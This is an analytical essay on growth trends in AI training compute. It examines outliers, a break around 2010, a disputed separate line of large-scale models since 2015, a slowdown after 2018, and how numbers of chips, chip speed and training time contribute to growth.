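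On the logarithmic scale, the 2023 data have a long tail of small models. The largest model is 3.2 OOM above the average, and the smallest is 5.8 OOM below it. The share of models within one standard deviation of the average, 44 of 64 or 69%, is close to what a bell curve would give. But the three models more than two standard deviations away are all small: Google's audio model AudioLM, the robotics model Swift and PeptideBERT. Swift and PeptideBERT are about three standard deviations below average, and a bell curve would place only about one model in 700 that far down.

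Skewness measures this lopsidedness. It is zero for a symmetrical distribution and negative when the lower tail is longer. The 2023 models have a skewness of about −1.0, while samples of 64 from a bell curve usually have a skewness between −0.6 and 0.6. Without Swift and PeptideBERT, two very small models, the skewness is about −0.5 and the standard deviation drops from 1.93 to 1.65 OOM, so these two models contribute about a quarter of that year's variance.

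This is a rough check on a single year. Neither Sevilla and colleagues nor Epoch AI reported a test of whether the residuals are normal or have fat tails. Epoch AI published a histogram of the residuals from 2010 to 2024 and used it to project how many future models will exceed a given amount of compute. It found that the shape of the distribution had no clear trend over time but differed greatly between individual years. Using the distribution from 2010 instead of 2017 could change the projected number of models by up to a factor of two.

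Before fitting its trends, the 2022 paper excluded any model whose log compute was more than two standard deviations below the average for its time. It kept unusually large models because they were of particular interest. The researchers chose the outliers by looking at the chart, then set a threshold to match. The paper's text compares models within 1.5 years of each other and reports five exclusions, but a table gives two years and a chart marks seven outliers. Both counts exceed the three that a bell curve would produce among 123 models.

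These exclusions help explain why the scatter was only about 1.3 OOM in 2022, compared with 1.8 OOM in 2024. The database's growth probably contributed too. Sevilla and colleagues expected a larger database to contain a higher share of little-cited papers, which tend to describe cheaper experiments.

Even the current database leaves out many small models. In 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 1e23 FLOP. Only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. The scatter among all AI models is therefore probably wider than 1.8 orders of magnitude.

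### Differences between fields and companies

Some of the scatter comes from combining fields that use very different amounts of compute. The median biology model of 2023 used 6.5e21 FLOP, about a fiftieth of the median for models listed only under language. Growth rates differ less between fields. For 2009 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found slopes of 0.6 orders of magnitude per year for vision, 0.7 for language and 0.5 for a mixed group that included speech, robotics and drawing.

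Games were the exception, with systems that the paper calls "all over the place". Facebook's poker program Pluribus and DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar came out less than four months apart in 2019, but AlphaStar used more than a million times as much compute. With this much scatter, the 13 systems could not establish that compute grew at all. The central slope was 0.8 OOM per year, with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 1.1. The paper suggests that different games may in effect be different fields, and notes that its sample mixed large corporate projects with much smaller ones.

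Looking at only one field does not necessarily reduce the scatter much. The standard deviation for notable language models since 2017 is 1.72 OOM, only slightly below the 1.81 OOM for all notable models. In autumn 2018, a small language model from KU Leuven and Apple appeared 17 days before Google's BERT-Large, which used almost 300,000 times as much compute.

Language models may have become more alike in training compute since then. In Epoch AI's database, those from 2018 have a standard deviation of 1.8 OOM, compared with 1.2 OOM for those from 2023. But citations accumulate slowly, so some small language models from 2023 may not have entered the database yet.

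The largest models from a single company also scatter widely around their trend. Epoch AI selected models that were among a company's own ten largest at release, and counted Google Brain, DeepMind and Google Research as one company. Google DeepMind's models scatter by 1.17 orders of magnitude, more than those at the frontier of the whole field. One likely reason is that a single company releases fewer models, so its ten largest include some far smaller than the top ten overall.

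Scatter around the trend makes growth rates for individual companies uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is 5.3x per year, the same as for the frontier as a whole, but the 90% interval is 2.5x to 10.2x. Using only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models raises the estimate to 10.9x, with an interval of 4.0x to 62.6x.

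## Did the trend change around 2010?

Training compute has grown much faster since about 2010 than it did before. The date and abruptness of the change are less certain, because very few earlier systems have compute estimates.

Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate lines to the earlier and later systems, first dividing them at the start of 2010 and then at the start of 2012:

| Period | Systems | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Fitted level, start to end (FLOP) |
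|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2009 | 19 | 21.3 (16.2 to 31.3) | 3e4 to 2e14 |
| 2010 to early 2022 | 98 | 5.6 (5.0 to 6.2) | 1e15 to 6e22 |
| 1952 to 2011 | 26 | 19.6 (15.6 to 25.0) | 1e4 to 3e15 |
| 2012 to early 2022 | 91 | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.7) | 1e17 to 6e22 |

Training compute grew by 0.17 OOM (1.5x) per year before 2010 and 0.65 OOM (4.4x) per year after. Splitting the data at 2012 instead barely changes either rate.

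An earlier, smaller collection gave a similar result. In 2019, Girish Sastry and colleagues added ten older papers to *AI and Compute*. Their addendum, in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, reports a doubling time of about two years between 1959 and 2012, and 3.4 months after that. The two studies are not fully independent because Sevilla and colleagues drew on previous datasets.

OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude (OOM) in its pre-2012 estimates. Errors of that size have little effect on the growth rate over 58 years. If the estimates were 1 OOM too low at one end of the period and correct at the other, the growth rate would be off by 0.017 OOM per year, and the doubling time would be 19 or 24 months instead of 21, depending on which end was too low.

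### How far the old trend falls short

The early line reaches 2e14 FLOP at the end of 2009. If it continued to grow at 0.17 OOM per year, it would reach about 2e16 FLOP in early 2022. The later line is at 6e22 FLOP by then, 6.4 OOM higher.

Uncertainty about the early growth rate does not fully explain this gap. At the fast end of the rate's interval, a doubling every 16.2 months, the early line would be steeper by 0.05 OOM per year. If the line kept its value at 1981, the middle of the period, it would be 2.2 OOM higher by 2022, which would still leave a gap of more than 4 OOM.

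The scatter of individual models can't explain the gap either. If the publication dates were evenly spread, the early fit's R-squared of 0.77 implies a residual standard deviation of about 1.5 OOM. The gap is four times as large, and it is between the centres of two groups, which can be estimated more precisely than any single model's position.

In Epoch AI's later list of notable models, the last model to fall below the early trend, extended forward, is a small language model from the University of Hyderabad, published in November 2018. Even PeptideBERT and Swift, the extreme low outliers of 2023, used slightly more compute than the early trend predicts for a typical model that year.

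### When did growth speed up?

Choosing a break date after looking at the data makes it too easy to find a break. A test designed for a date fixed in advance is for checking whether the slopes before and after that date differ by more than chance would produce. An analyst who tries every date and keeps the one with the strongest result has run many such tests, and that result will often look significant even if the trend never changed.

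The usual remedy is to compare the largest result with a stricter threshold. *Structural Breaks*, a set of lecture slides by Hansen (2012), also recommends ignoring candidate dates in the first and last 15% of the observations, where the tests are misleading. In the 2022 fits, 19 of the 117 systems (16%) are from before 2010. A break in 2010 therefore falls just inside the range of dates that can be tested, and the procedure could not assess one much earlier.

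The slopes differ by 0.48 OOM per year, roughly ten times the standard error implied by their intervals. Chance would almost never produce a difference this large, even when the date of the change is chosen from more than a hundred candidates.

To date the change, Sevilla and colleagues compared 2010 with 2012 and chose between them mainly on historical grounds. They did not use the common method described in *Break Date Estimation for Models with Deterministic Structural Change* (Harvey and Leybourne, 2013), which fits the data with a break at each possible date and keeps the date that gives the smallest sum of squared residuals.

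The published trend lines allow a rough estimate of when the trend changed. When the data are split at 2010, the two lines cross in mid-2008. With a scatter of 1.5 orders of magnitude around the early line, the standard error of that date is about a year and a half, so any year from 2005 to 2011 is plausible. The lines from a split at 2012 cross in about 2009, give or take a year.

Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010 to the more familiar starting point, AlexNet in September 2012, partly because AlexNet's main features were not new. Neural networks at least as large had existed since the early 2000s, and by 2010 some had nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight. Researchers had recognised that graphics processors (GPUs) were useful for training by 2005 and were using them for image-recognition networks by 2006. Neural networks had also beaten previous results in handwriting recognition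 and language modelling by 2011, and speech researchers were adopting them between 2009 and early 2012.

These arguments are about when a method spread, which may not be when compute growth changed. But the compute estimates also suggest that the change began before AlexNet. All ten models from 2010 and 2011 in Epoch AI's list lie above the early trend line extended forward, by 1.3 OOM on average, though four come from one Swiss laboratory, IDSIA, so the ten are not all independent. A vision network published two months before AlexNet also used more compute, 6.0e17 FLOP compared with AlexNet's 4.7e17.

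### A kink or a jump?

The simplest description of the change is a kink, where the slope changes but the level does not jump. Sevilla and colleagues saw no noticeable discontinuity between the two eras. Their two trend lines differ by 0.7 OOM at the start of 2010, with a standard error of about 0.8 OOM. The data are therefore consistent with a kink, but also with a tenfold jump.

Record-setting models give some reason to suspect a jump, although trends fitted to them are fragile. The trend fitted to the ten records up to 2009 ends at 3e14 FLOP, while the trend fitted to the next seven starts at 6e16 FLOP.

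### Did growth accelerate gradually?

A gradual acceleration could also look like two straight lines. One candidate is hyperbolic growth:

C = A / (T − t)^k

Here A and k are constants, and T is a future date. The growth rate is proportional to k / (T − t), so it keeps rising and becomes infinite at T. On a logarithmic chart, the curve bends upwards throughout, so it has no single break date.

Recent models have used far less compute than a hyperbola predicts, which counts against this form. A hyperbola through the fitted levels of 3e4 FLOP in 1952, 1e15 in 2010 and 6e22 in early 2022 puts T in late 2028 and implies growth of about 14x per year in early 2022. By July 2025, the typical notable model would have used more than 1e28 FLOP, at least twenty times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest model in the database.

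Epoch AI tested hyperbolic growth in 2024, but only on models from 2010 onwards. For frontier models, a hyperbola fit clearly worse than a straight line, with a prediction error of 1.02 against 0.74. For all notable models, the two fit about equally well. The hyperbola had a slightly lower prediction error (3.24 against 3.27) but a slightly worse BIC score, and it had the better BIC score in 24% of resampled datasets.

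A more gradual acceleration is harder to rule out. If the growth rate rose by the same amount every year, it would have to go from 3.7x per year in 2010 to 5.9x in mid-2025 to match the average rates of both eras. The scatter of notable models could easily hide a change of that size. But the same curve implies that training compute fell until the late 1960s.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute growth for notable models have risen from 3.2x per year with data up to June 2020 to 4.1x in the 2024 update and 4.7x in the latest fit. An acceleration would produce this pattern, but so could changes in the database and its rules for including models. For frontier models, by contrast, growth slowed after about 2018.

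None of these fits covers the decades before 2010. Epoch AI left to future work the question of whether growth in training compute accelerated smoothly over the longer period, and no test of this appears to have been published by late 2026.

The early data include only 19 systems over 58 years, or about one every three years. That is enough to estimate an average growth rate but not to trace how it changed. If nine of the systems were evenly spread over 1990 to 2009, with a scatter of 1.5 OOM, the estimated growth rate for those two decades would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.17 OOM per year. An estimate of 0.17 OOM per year would then be compatible with anything from no growth to a doubling every 11 months.

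In *Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) proposed such an earlier change. He estimated that the power available to individual AI programs stayed almost constant at 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990, then doubled every year. MIPS measures computer speed, while training compute also depends on how long a program runs. On the early trend line, training compute rose about 120,000-fold over those thirty years. If computers had stayed at the same speed, a training run that took one hour in 1960 would have grown to 14 years by 1990. The milestone systems must therefore have used faster computers than Moravec's typical program.

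### Could the choice of systems create the break?

Moravec's series has a related weakness. Hanson (1998) noted in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* that the series compares the supercomputers of AI's pioneers in 1960 with typical workstations in 1990, and asked whether the argument was about the median researcher's computer. A series will understate growth if it moves from the best machines to ordinary ones, and exaggerate it if it does the reverse.

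The training compute data could contain the second kind of error. Older systems usually enter the database because they later proved important, whatever their size. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that their notability criteria favour large models among recent systems. They also expected a bigger collection to add more low-compute experiments from recent years than from earlier decades, because old papers with few citations are harder to find.

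Selection could change the date or size of the break, but it is unlikely to have created the whole effect. If the early data captured typical systems and the recent data captured only the top 1% by compute, the recent average would be higher even without a change in trend. Assuming the full population followed a bell curve with a scatter of 1.8 OOM, this difference in selection would raise the recent average by 4.8 OOM, which is less than the 6.4 OOM gap.

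The record-setting models, which overlooked small models cannot affect, support the same conclusion. Their training compute doubled every 19.9 months before 2010 (95% interval 14.4 to 30.4) and every 7.2 months from 2010 to 2016 (3.1 to 11.9).

### Spending and hardware

The change has a plausible economic explanation. The compute a developer can buy depends on its budget and on the price of computation:

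compute = spending × operations per dollar

Because the two terms multiply, their growth rates in OOM per year add. If budgets stay flat, compute grows only as fast as hardware improves.

According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), training compute before 2010 roughly tracked hardware price-performance, which doubled about every two years. That doubling accounts for 0.15 orders of magnitude per year of the early trend, leaving only 0.02 for growth in spending, or about 5% per year. The interval around the early trend is consistent with anything from an 8% annual fall in spending to an 18% annual rise.

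Spending can also fall fast enough to cancel hardware progress. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later version of Moravec's chart, puts the cost of a computer used in AI research at the equivalent of millions of dollars in 1960 and a few thousand in 1990. Researchers had many more machines by then, but each was no faster than before.

After 2010, spending on training grew much faster than hardware improved. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) estimates that compute per dollar rose between 50-fold and 200-fold over fifteen years, or 0.11 to 0.15 OOM per year. That is no faster than before 2010. In the latest fit to notable models, training compute grows by 0.67 OOM per year, so spending must have grown by 0.52 to 0.56 OOM per year (about 3.3x to 3.6x). On these figures, higher spending accounts for the entire acceleration.

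Other estimates for the later period are similar. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) divides compute growth of 5x per year by hardware growth of 1.4x to get spending growth of about 3.6x. In Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, training costs for frontier language models grew 3.5x per year.

Some of the growth attributed to spending around 2010 may instead have come from better use of existing hardware, because the switch to GPUs gave AI researchers more operations per dollar than general hardware trends suggest. OpenAI describes GPU use in machine learning as uncommon before 2012, while Sevilla and colleagues call it common for large models by 2010. But such a switch happens only once, and even a hundredfold gain would be 2 OOM, less than a third of the gap that had opened by 2022.

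## Did a separate line of very large models begin in 2015, and did growth slow after 2018?

Growth in the largest models' training compute probably slowed in the late 2010s, from about 6x per year to a little over 4x. The evidence for a separate line of very large models is weaker, because the method used to find it would split almost any scattered data into two lines. Much of the disagreement is about two Go programs from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and how to count their compute.

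### How the dispute developed

The argument began with OpenAI's 2018 analysis, in which Amodei and Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems, aiming to be right within a factor of 2 to 3. They chose systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and whose papers gave enough detail for an estimate. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5x per year. They expected cost and physics to end the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would end soon.

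In 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and argued that growth had stalled right after OpenAI described it. According to Sevilla and colleagues' summary of the analysis, GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which came out 31 months earlier. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have grown about 590-fold in that time. Lyzhov put the doubling time for 2018 to 2020 at more than two years.

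*AI and Compute*, a January 2022 report by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described the 3.4-month doubling as continuing more or less without interruption into the period of GPT-3. Later estimates contradict this. In Epoch AI's list of notable models, GPT-3 used about 660,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, a doubling every 4.8 months. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months, GPT-3 would have used about 140 million times as much.

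A month later, Sevilla and colleagues proposed a way to reconcile the fast and slow estimates. Using data on 98 systems since 2010, they argued that a separate group of "large-scale" models began in late 2015 with DeepMind's AlphaGo. The training compute of these models started 2 to 3 orders of magnitude (OOM) above that of the others and doubled every 9.9 months (95% interval 7.7 to 17.1). The compute of the remaining "regular-scale" models kept doubling every 5.7 months. On this view, OpenAI had mixed the two groups, so its growth rate included the jump from one to the other. Sevilla and colleagues were not confident in the distinction, and described their three eras as one of their "more speculative contributions".

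In December 2023, Lohn returned to a single trend line, but one with a bend. Among models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder, growth slowed after about 2017. The bent line fit better than a straight one by 32 points on BIC, a score for comparing fits, and Lohn counts a difference of 5 to 10 points as strong evidence. Lohn also pointed to the lengthening gaps between OpenAI's GPT models, which were about 250, 500 and 1,000 days. The gaps alone are weak evidence about growth in compute, because compute rose by a different factor each time. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, it grew by about 4.5x per year, close to the general trend.

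Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in 2024 using the ten largest models to date. It described a single frontier trend whose growth slowed to 4.2x per year (90% interval 3.6x to 4.9x) after 2018. Epoch AI has since dropped the separate large-scale line and now uses "large-scale" for any model above 1e23 FLOP, regardless of the model's distance from the trend.

### Cutting one cloud in two

Sevilla and colleagues identified the large-scale models by first picking out the systems that looked unusually large on the chart. They then set a cutoff to match those picks, at 0.76 standard deviations above the average for a system's contemporaries.

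This rule selects models for their high residuals, and models with high residuals will lie on a higher line whatever the data look like. Suppose that there is only one trend, with slope b and normally distributed residuals of standard deviation s. A cut at 0.76 standard deviations puts 22% of the models in the upper group. Their average residual is 1.34s, and the average for the rest is −0.39s. Separate fits to the two groups would give, on average:

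upper line: a + b t + 1.34 s

lower line: a + b t − 0.39 s

The lines are parallel and 1.72s apart (the rounded figures add up to slightly more). For models from 2016 to 2022, s was about 1.3 OOM, so a single trend would produce two lines about 2.2 OOM apart. Sevilla and colleagues put 20 of 83 models (24%) in the upper group and found a gap of 2 to 3 OOM. So neither the size of the upper group nor its gap from the other models is evidence of a second trend.

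The slopes are harder to explain this way, because the published lines are not parallel. In the fit with 20 large-scale models, the upper group doubled every 10.3 months and the lower group every 6.0 months, so the gap between them shrank from 3.0 to 1.8 orders of magnitude over six years. The 95% intervals for the two doubling times (7.6 to 21.9 months and 4.6 to 8.5 months) overlap slightly, so chance could explain some of the difference. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero could explain more, because two very high points near the start of a series flatten the fitted line.

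Training compute later grew faster than the slow upper line predicted. The geometric mean of training compute for the ten largest models in Epoch AI's list rose about 160-fold between the end of 2021 and September 2025, or 4.0x per year. The upper line's doubling time of 9.9 months would have given a 22-fold increase.

### Is there a gap between the groups?

If two separate lines existed, relatively few models should lie between them. When Sevilla and colleagues lowered the cut from 0.76 to 0.6 and then 0.54, the upper group's doubling time changed only from 10.3 months to 10.7 and 11.6. That stability does not support a split, because a single cloud would also give similar slopes at any cut. The group sizes are more informative, because lowering the cut from 0.76 to 0.54 raises the upper group from 20 models to 32. The boundary between the supposed groups is therefore crowded, with 12 models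 in a narrow band where a bell curve would put about six.

The researchers also named 13 models that they could reasonably have put on either side, a large number for a group of about 20. These include OpenAI's DALL-E, Google's Switch and NVIDIA's Megatron-LM.

Newer data show no gap either. Epoch AI's list has 62 models from 2021, which divide up as follows:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Models from 2021 |
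|---|---|
| Below 1e19 | 4 |
| 1e19 to 1e20 | 9 |
| 1e20 to 1e21 | 5 |
| 1e21 to 1e22 | 12 |
| 1e22 to 1e23 | 24 |
| 1e23 to 1e24 | 6 |
| 1e24 and above | 2 |

A cut at 0.76 standard deviations above that year's average would fall at about 7e22 FLOP, in the row with the most models. The only hint of a second cluster is among small models, between 1e19 and 1e20 FLOP. The counts show no sign of a separate group at the top, though they cover a single year, and two broad groups could overlap enough to hide a gap.

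The starting date is doubtful too. Sevilla and colleagues applied the high cutoff only to the later years, although applying it to earlier data would also have produced a "large-scale" group. But record-setting models gave them separate evidence for a change in 2015. Their fitted line for the records before 2016 ends at 3e18 FLOP, and the next line starts at 4e21 FLOP, or at 1e21 without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

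That jump has almost disappeared from the current data. In Epoch AI's list, a language model called SNM-skip had already used 3.0e20 FLOP in December 2014. AlphaGo Fan, the first version of AlphaGo and the supposed start of the new era, used 3.8e20 FLOP in October 2015, only about 27% more. It lies 0.1 OOM below a line fitted to the ten records from June 2012 to September 2016, which rises by 0.97 OOM per year.

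### Would budgets or a better test settle it?

Sevilla and colleagues preferred the two-line explanation partly because, they argued, companies were willing from 2016 to spend far more on a few flagship projects than earlier trends would have predicted. They cited outside cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3.

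Budgets could provide evidence that doesn't depend on where an analyst divides the data, but these figures are too rough. If GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero for 13% of the cost, the price per unit of compute fell more than elevenfold in under three years. Hardware did not improve nearly that fast, so the estimates probably assume different prices. High spending alone would not show that these models form a separate category, because some budgets are always the largest. There would also have to be a gap between ordinary budgets and flagship ones. The researchers acknowledged that, without inside knowledge, they could not tell whether these projects were categorically different.

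A mixture model would be a better test. Instead of sorting the models in advance, it assumes that each one belongs to the upper line with probability w and to the lower line otherwise:

density of log C = w × N(a₁ + b₁t, s₁²) + (1 − w) × N(a₂ + b₂t, s₂²)

Here N is a normal distribution with the given mean and variance. The fitting procedure estimates both lines, both scatters and w together. An analyst can then compare the result with a single line using BIC, which in general is

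BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of models and L is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the fit makes the data. Lower scores are better, and the first term penalizes complexity. The mixture has seven parameters and a single line has three (its intercept, slope and scatter). With 83 models, the mixture would have to reduce −2 ln L by more than 4 × ln 83, or 17.7 points, to win.

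The single-line alternative should also allow for skewed residuals. Training compute has a long tail of small models, and a two-line mixture could fit its second line to that tail. The result would look like two trends but wouldn't be evidence of a flagship category. Neither Sevilla and colleagues nor Epoch AI's 2024 update reports a mixture fit.

### Four shapes for the trend

Epoch AI compared four shapes for a single trend: a straight line, a line with a kink, a line that can also jump, and a hyperbola. For the kink and the jump, it tried different break dates and kept the one with the best BIC among those that left at least ten models on each side.

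The table shows each shape's BIC minus that of the straight line, so negative numbers favour the more complicated shape. The number in brackets is the share of 1,000 resampled data sets in which that shape beat the straight line.

| Shape | All notable models | Frontier models | Frontier without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kink | +6.2 (42%) | −37.9 (100%) | −20.9 (100%) |
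| Jump | +9.5 (46%) | −44.2 (100%) | −19.2 (100%) |
| Hyperbola | +2.7 (24%) | +36.7 (0%) | +39.1 (0%) |

For notable models, a straight line has the best score. The best fit with a kink accelerates to 5.6x per year from December 2018, but the data barely constrain the date or the later growth rate. The 90% interval for the break date runs from November 2013 to October 2023, and the interval for the later growth rate runs from 3.9x to more than 100,000x per year. The implausibly high upper end comes from resamples in which the break falls so late that only a few models determine the new slope.

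For frontier models, a jump and a kink both fit much better than a straight line. This does not depend on defining the frontier as the top ten models, since the jump also fit better than the straight line in every resample for each cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20. The jump scores 6 points better than the kink when the two Go programs are included, but without them the kink scores less than 2 points better, which is negligible on Lohn's scale.

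The resampling percentages exaggerate the case for a break. Each resample draws models at random with replacement, so some appear several times, and a flexible curve can bend towards the repeated points. For the notable models, for example, the jump scores 9.5 points worse than the straight line on the real data, which is outside the 90% interval across resamples (13.1 points better to 9.0 points worse).

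The frontier scores on the real data are still strong evidence. BIC treats every model as independent, which is wrong for families such as PaLM and the models built from it. But even if this dependence halved the effective number of frontier models, from about 90 to 45, the kink would still be about 7 BIC points ahead with the Go programs excluded.

Adding a break reduces the scatter much less in Epoch AI's cross-validation. When the Go programs are included, allowing a jump lowers the mean squared error from 0.74 to 0.60, and the typical residual from 0.86 to 0.77 OOM. Without them, a kink lowers the mean squared error only from 0.53 to 0.51, and a jump raises it to 0.54.

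By the standard formula, a BIC lead of 20.9 points with about 90 models means that the kink reduces the variance around the line by about 28% within the sample. In cross-validation the reduction is only 4%, so most of the apparent gain does not carry over to models left out of the fit.

Epoch AI found the same conflict in the data on Google DeepMind's largest models but made the opposite choice. Adding a jump to the trend improved BIC by 34 points but raised the cross-validation error from 1.37 to 1.50, so Epoch AI kept the straight line. By that standard, the case for a break at the frontier is reasonable but not overwhelming.

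### The weight of two Go programs

The kinked fit gives recent growth of 3.3x per year (90% interval 2.8x to 4.1x) with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in the data, and 4.2x without them. Over five years, the higher rate leads to about three times as much compute as the lower rate.

Two models out of about 90 can have this much influence because they are very high points just before the break in the kinked line, which Epoch AI places in January 2018. The line's two halves must meet at the break, so the two models raise the point where they meet, which makes the line steeper before the break and flatter after it. If the line can jump at the break, the halves don't have to meet, so the recent growth rate changes less, from 4.4x with the two models to 4.8x without them.

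Allowing a jump creates a different problem, because growth can then look faster in both periods than it was overall. When Sevilla and colleagues compared their data with OpenAI's, training compute in their data doubled every 3.7 months from AlexNet to AlphaZero in December 2017 and every 4.5 months after that, but only every 5.7 months over the whole period. This is possible because the fitted level drops twentyfold at the boundary, from 1e21 to 5e19 FLOP. The drop reflects the mix of models rather than a sudden cut in training compute, since the first line ends among DeepMind's huge Go programs and the second starts among many much smaller models.

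Epoch AI excluded the two programs as "non-central examples of modern machine learning" because they learned from simulated games. This is a reason to count them differently, but a poor reason to drop them. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, OpenAI's Dota 2 program, also learned from simulated games, yet Epoch AI did not exclude them. Dropping points because they lie far from a line also makes the line seem to fit better than it does. Simulation has also become less unusual now that language-model developers use reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

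Every model could stay if compute were counted by the same rule for all of them. Epoch AI may be moving in that direction, since its current list keeps both programs but with far lower estimates than those behind the dispute. If the new estimates exclude the compute used for simulated games, the estimates for other game-playing systems should exclude it too.

The revision weakens the best-known comparison in OpenAI's analysis, between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. On the new figures, compute rose about 1,400-fold between the two, doubling every 5.8 months instead of every 3.4. But the same list still shows fast growth without AlphaGo Zero, since its figure for GNMT, Google's translation system of September 2016, implies a doubling every 3.5 months since AlexNet.

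GNMT's compute figure is partly a guess. It matches a calculation in which OpenAI estimated the compute for a known training run and multiplied it by about 32, because the production system used much more data but made fewer passes over it. The plausible range for that factor was 10 to 100. Even with a factor of 10, the doubling time since AlexNet would be about four months.

With the compute estimates for the Go programs revised downwards, GNMT becomes the record holder for training compute, and the stall that Lyzhov described starts earlier. The record then rose only 1.3-fold in almost three years, until NVIDIA's first Megatron models appeared in September 2019. Lyzhov was therefore right that the record had hardly risen for some years, but models below the record were getting closer to it.

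### How sharp was the slowdown?

The table shows the geometric mean of training compute for the ten largest models released up to each date. This average depends less on any single estimate than the record does. The data come from Epoch AI's list, with its current figures for the Go programs.

| Date | Geometric mean of the ten largest (FLOP) | Growth per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
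| End of 2012 | 1.2e17 | |
| End of 2014 | 5.7e18 | 6.8x |
| End of 2017 | 8.8e20 | 5.4x |
| End of 2019 | 2.3e22 | 5.1x |
| End of 2022 | 1.5e24 | 4.1x |
| September 2025 | 7.4e25 | 4.3x |

Growth since the end of 2017 averages 4.4x per year, close to Epoch AI's 4.2x. Growth slowed over several years, rather than suddenly in 2018, and then leveled off at a little over 4x. A kinked fit puts the change at a single date, and if the true change was gradual, small changes in the data will shift the best date. Without the Go programs, the 90% interval for the break is correspondingly wide, from October 2016 to August 2019.

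The top-ten rule may also have created some of the slowdown. In the early 2010s, the database held so few models that almost any model could qualify. Counting only models since 2010, all 18 published by the end of 2012 were among the ten largest when they came out, compared with only 16 of 62 in 2021. The frontier therefore changed from a sample of ordinary notable models to only the largest ones.

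Gradually tightening the rule for selecting models makes growth look faster while the rule is changing. If residuals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.8 OOM, moving from all models to the top 27% raises the group's average by 2.2 OOM. Spread over 2010 to 2018, that adds almost 0.3 OOM per year to the early slope. The apparent slowdown is no larger than this. Epoch AI found frontier growth of 6.9x per year with data up to June 2020 and 4.2x after 2018, a difference of about 0.2 OOM per year.

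This calculation probably overstates the effect, because some models from before 2010 would have competed for places in the top ten. But the training compute of record-setting models, a measure that does not depend on filling ten places, also grew more slowly in later years, from about 9x per year before 2016 to 4.8x after 2020. Some real slowdown seems likely, but its size is uncertain. Refitting the frontier from about 2014, once the database had filled up, would be a simple check.

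More recent fits do not settle whether growth slowed after 2018. Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate for frontier language models is 5x per year since 2020, with an interval wide enough to include 4.2x. But that series starts too late to show a change in 2018, and the latest fit to all notable models assumes a constant growth rate.

Epoch AI suggests that growth slowed because developers used up a "compute overhang". In the early 2010s, far more computing power was available than their experiments used, so once deep learning had proved successful, they could scale up quickly with small but growing clusters of chips. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to build. This fits OpenAI's history of the period, in which most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs and large-scale ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. Epoch AI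 is not confident in the explanation. If it is right, the overhang would have run out at different times for different developers, which is another reason to expect a gradual change.

Sevilla and colleagues listed other possible causes of slower growth among the largest models. The global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 came too late to start a slowdown in 2018, though it may have prolonged one. The difficulty of splitting a model across many chips fits the timing better. They also suggested that budgets were reaching a limit, and noted that Google's T5 project might have cost $10 million in total. Any such limit was temporary, since the average training compute of the ten largest models rose almost 50-fold between the end of 2022 and September 2025.

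## Why do some models land far from the trend?

Models differ in training compute mainly because some developers use far more chips than others and a developer can use only a fraction of the chips it has. A model can fall almost any distance below the trend but cannot rise nearly as far above it, because no developer has ten or a hundred times as many chips as the other leading developers.

### Chips, speed, utilisation and time

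Taking logarithms turns the hardware formula for training compute from a product into a sum:

log C = log(chips) + log(speed) + log(utilisation) + log(time)

Using twice the usual number of chips raises a model's training compute by 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOM), and training for half the usual time lowers it by the same amount.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier models has grown about 4.2x per year since 2018, with the number of chips growing 1.69x per year, training time 1.53x and chip speed 1.41x. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about two-fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest.

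*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) provides a partial check on the trend in training compute. It reports that the leading machines gained 1.6x per year in number of chips and 1.6x in speed per chip, which together raised their performance about 2.5x per year. Longer training runs (1.53x) and better utilisation (about 1.1x) bring the annual growth to 4.3x, close to the growth in training compute.

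Individual models do not match these averages on every factor. GPT-4 was trained on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 23 months later, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, each about three times as fast as an A100, for 90 to 165 days. The table uses the geometric mean of each range and assumes equal chip utilisation.

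| Factor | Trend growth per year | Trend over 23 months (OOM) | GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Training time | 1.53x | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| All three | 3.6x | 1.08 | 0.99 |

GPT-4.5 used an estimated 2e26 FLOP, about ten times GPT-4's compute and slightly less than the three trends imply. Faster chips contributed more than usual because OpenAI moved up a whole chip generation. A longer training run contributed less than usual, so the two deviations nearly cancelled out.

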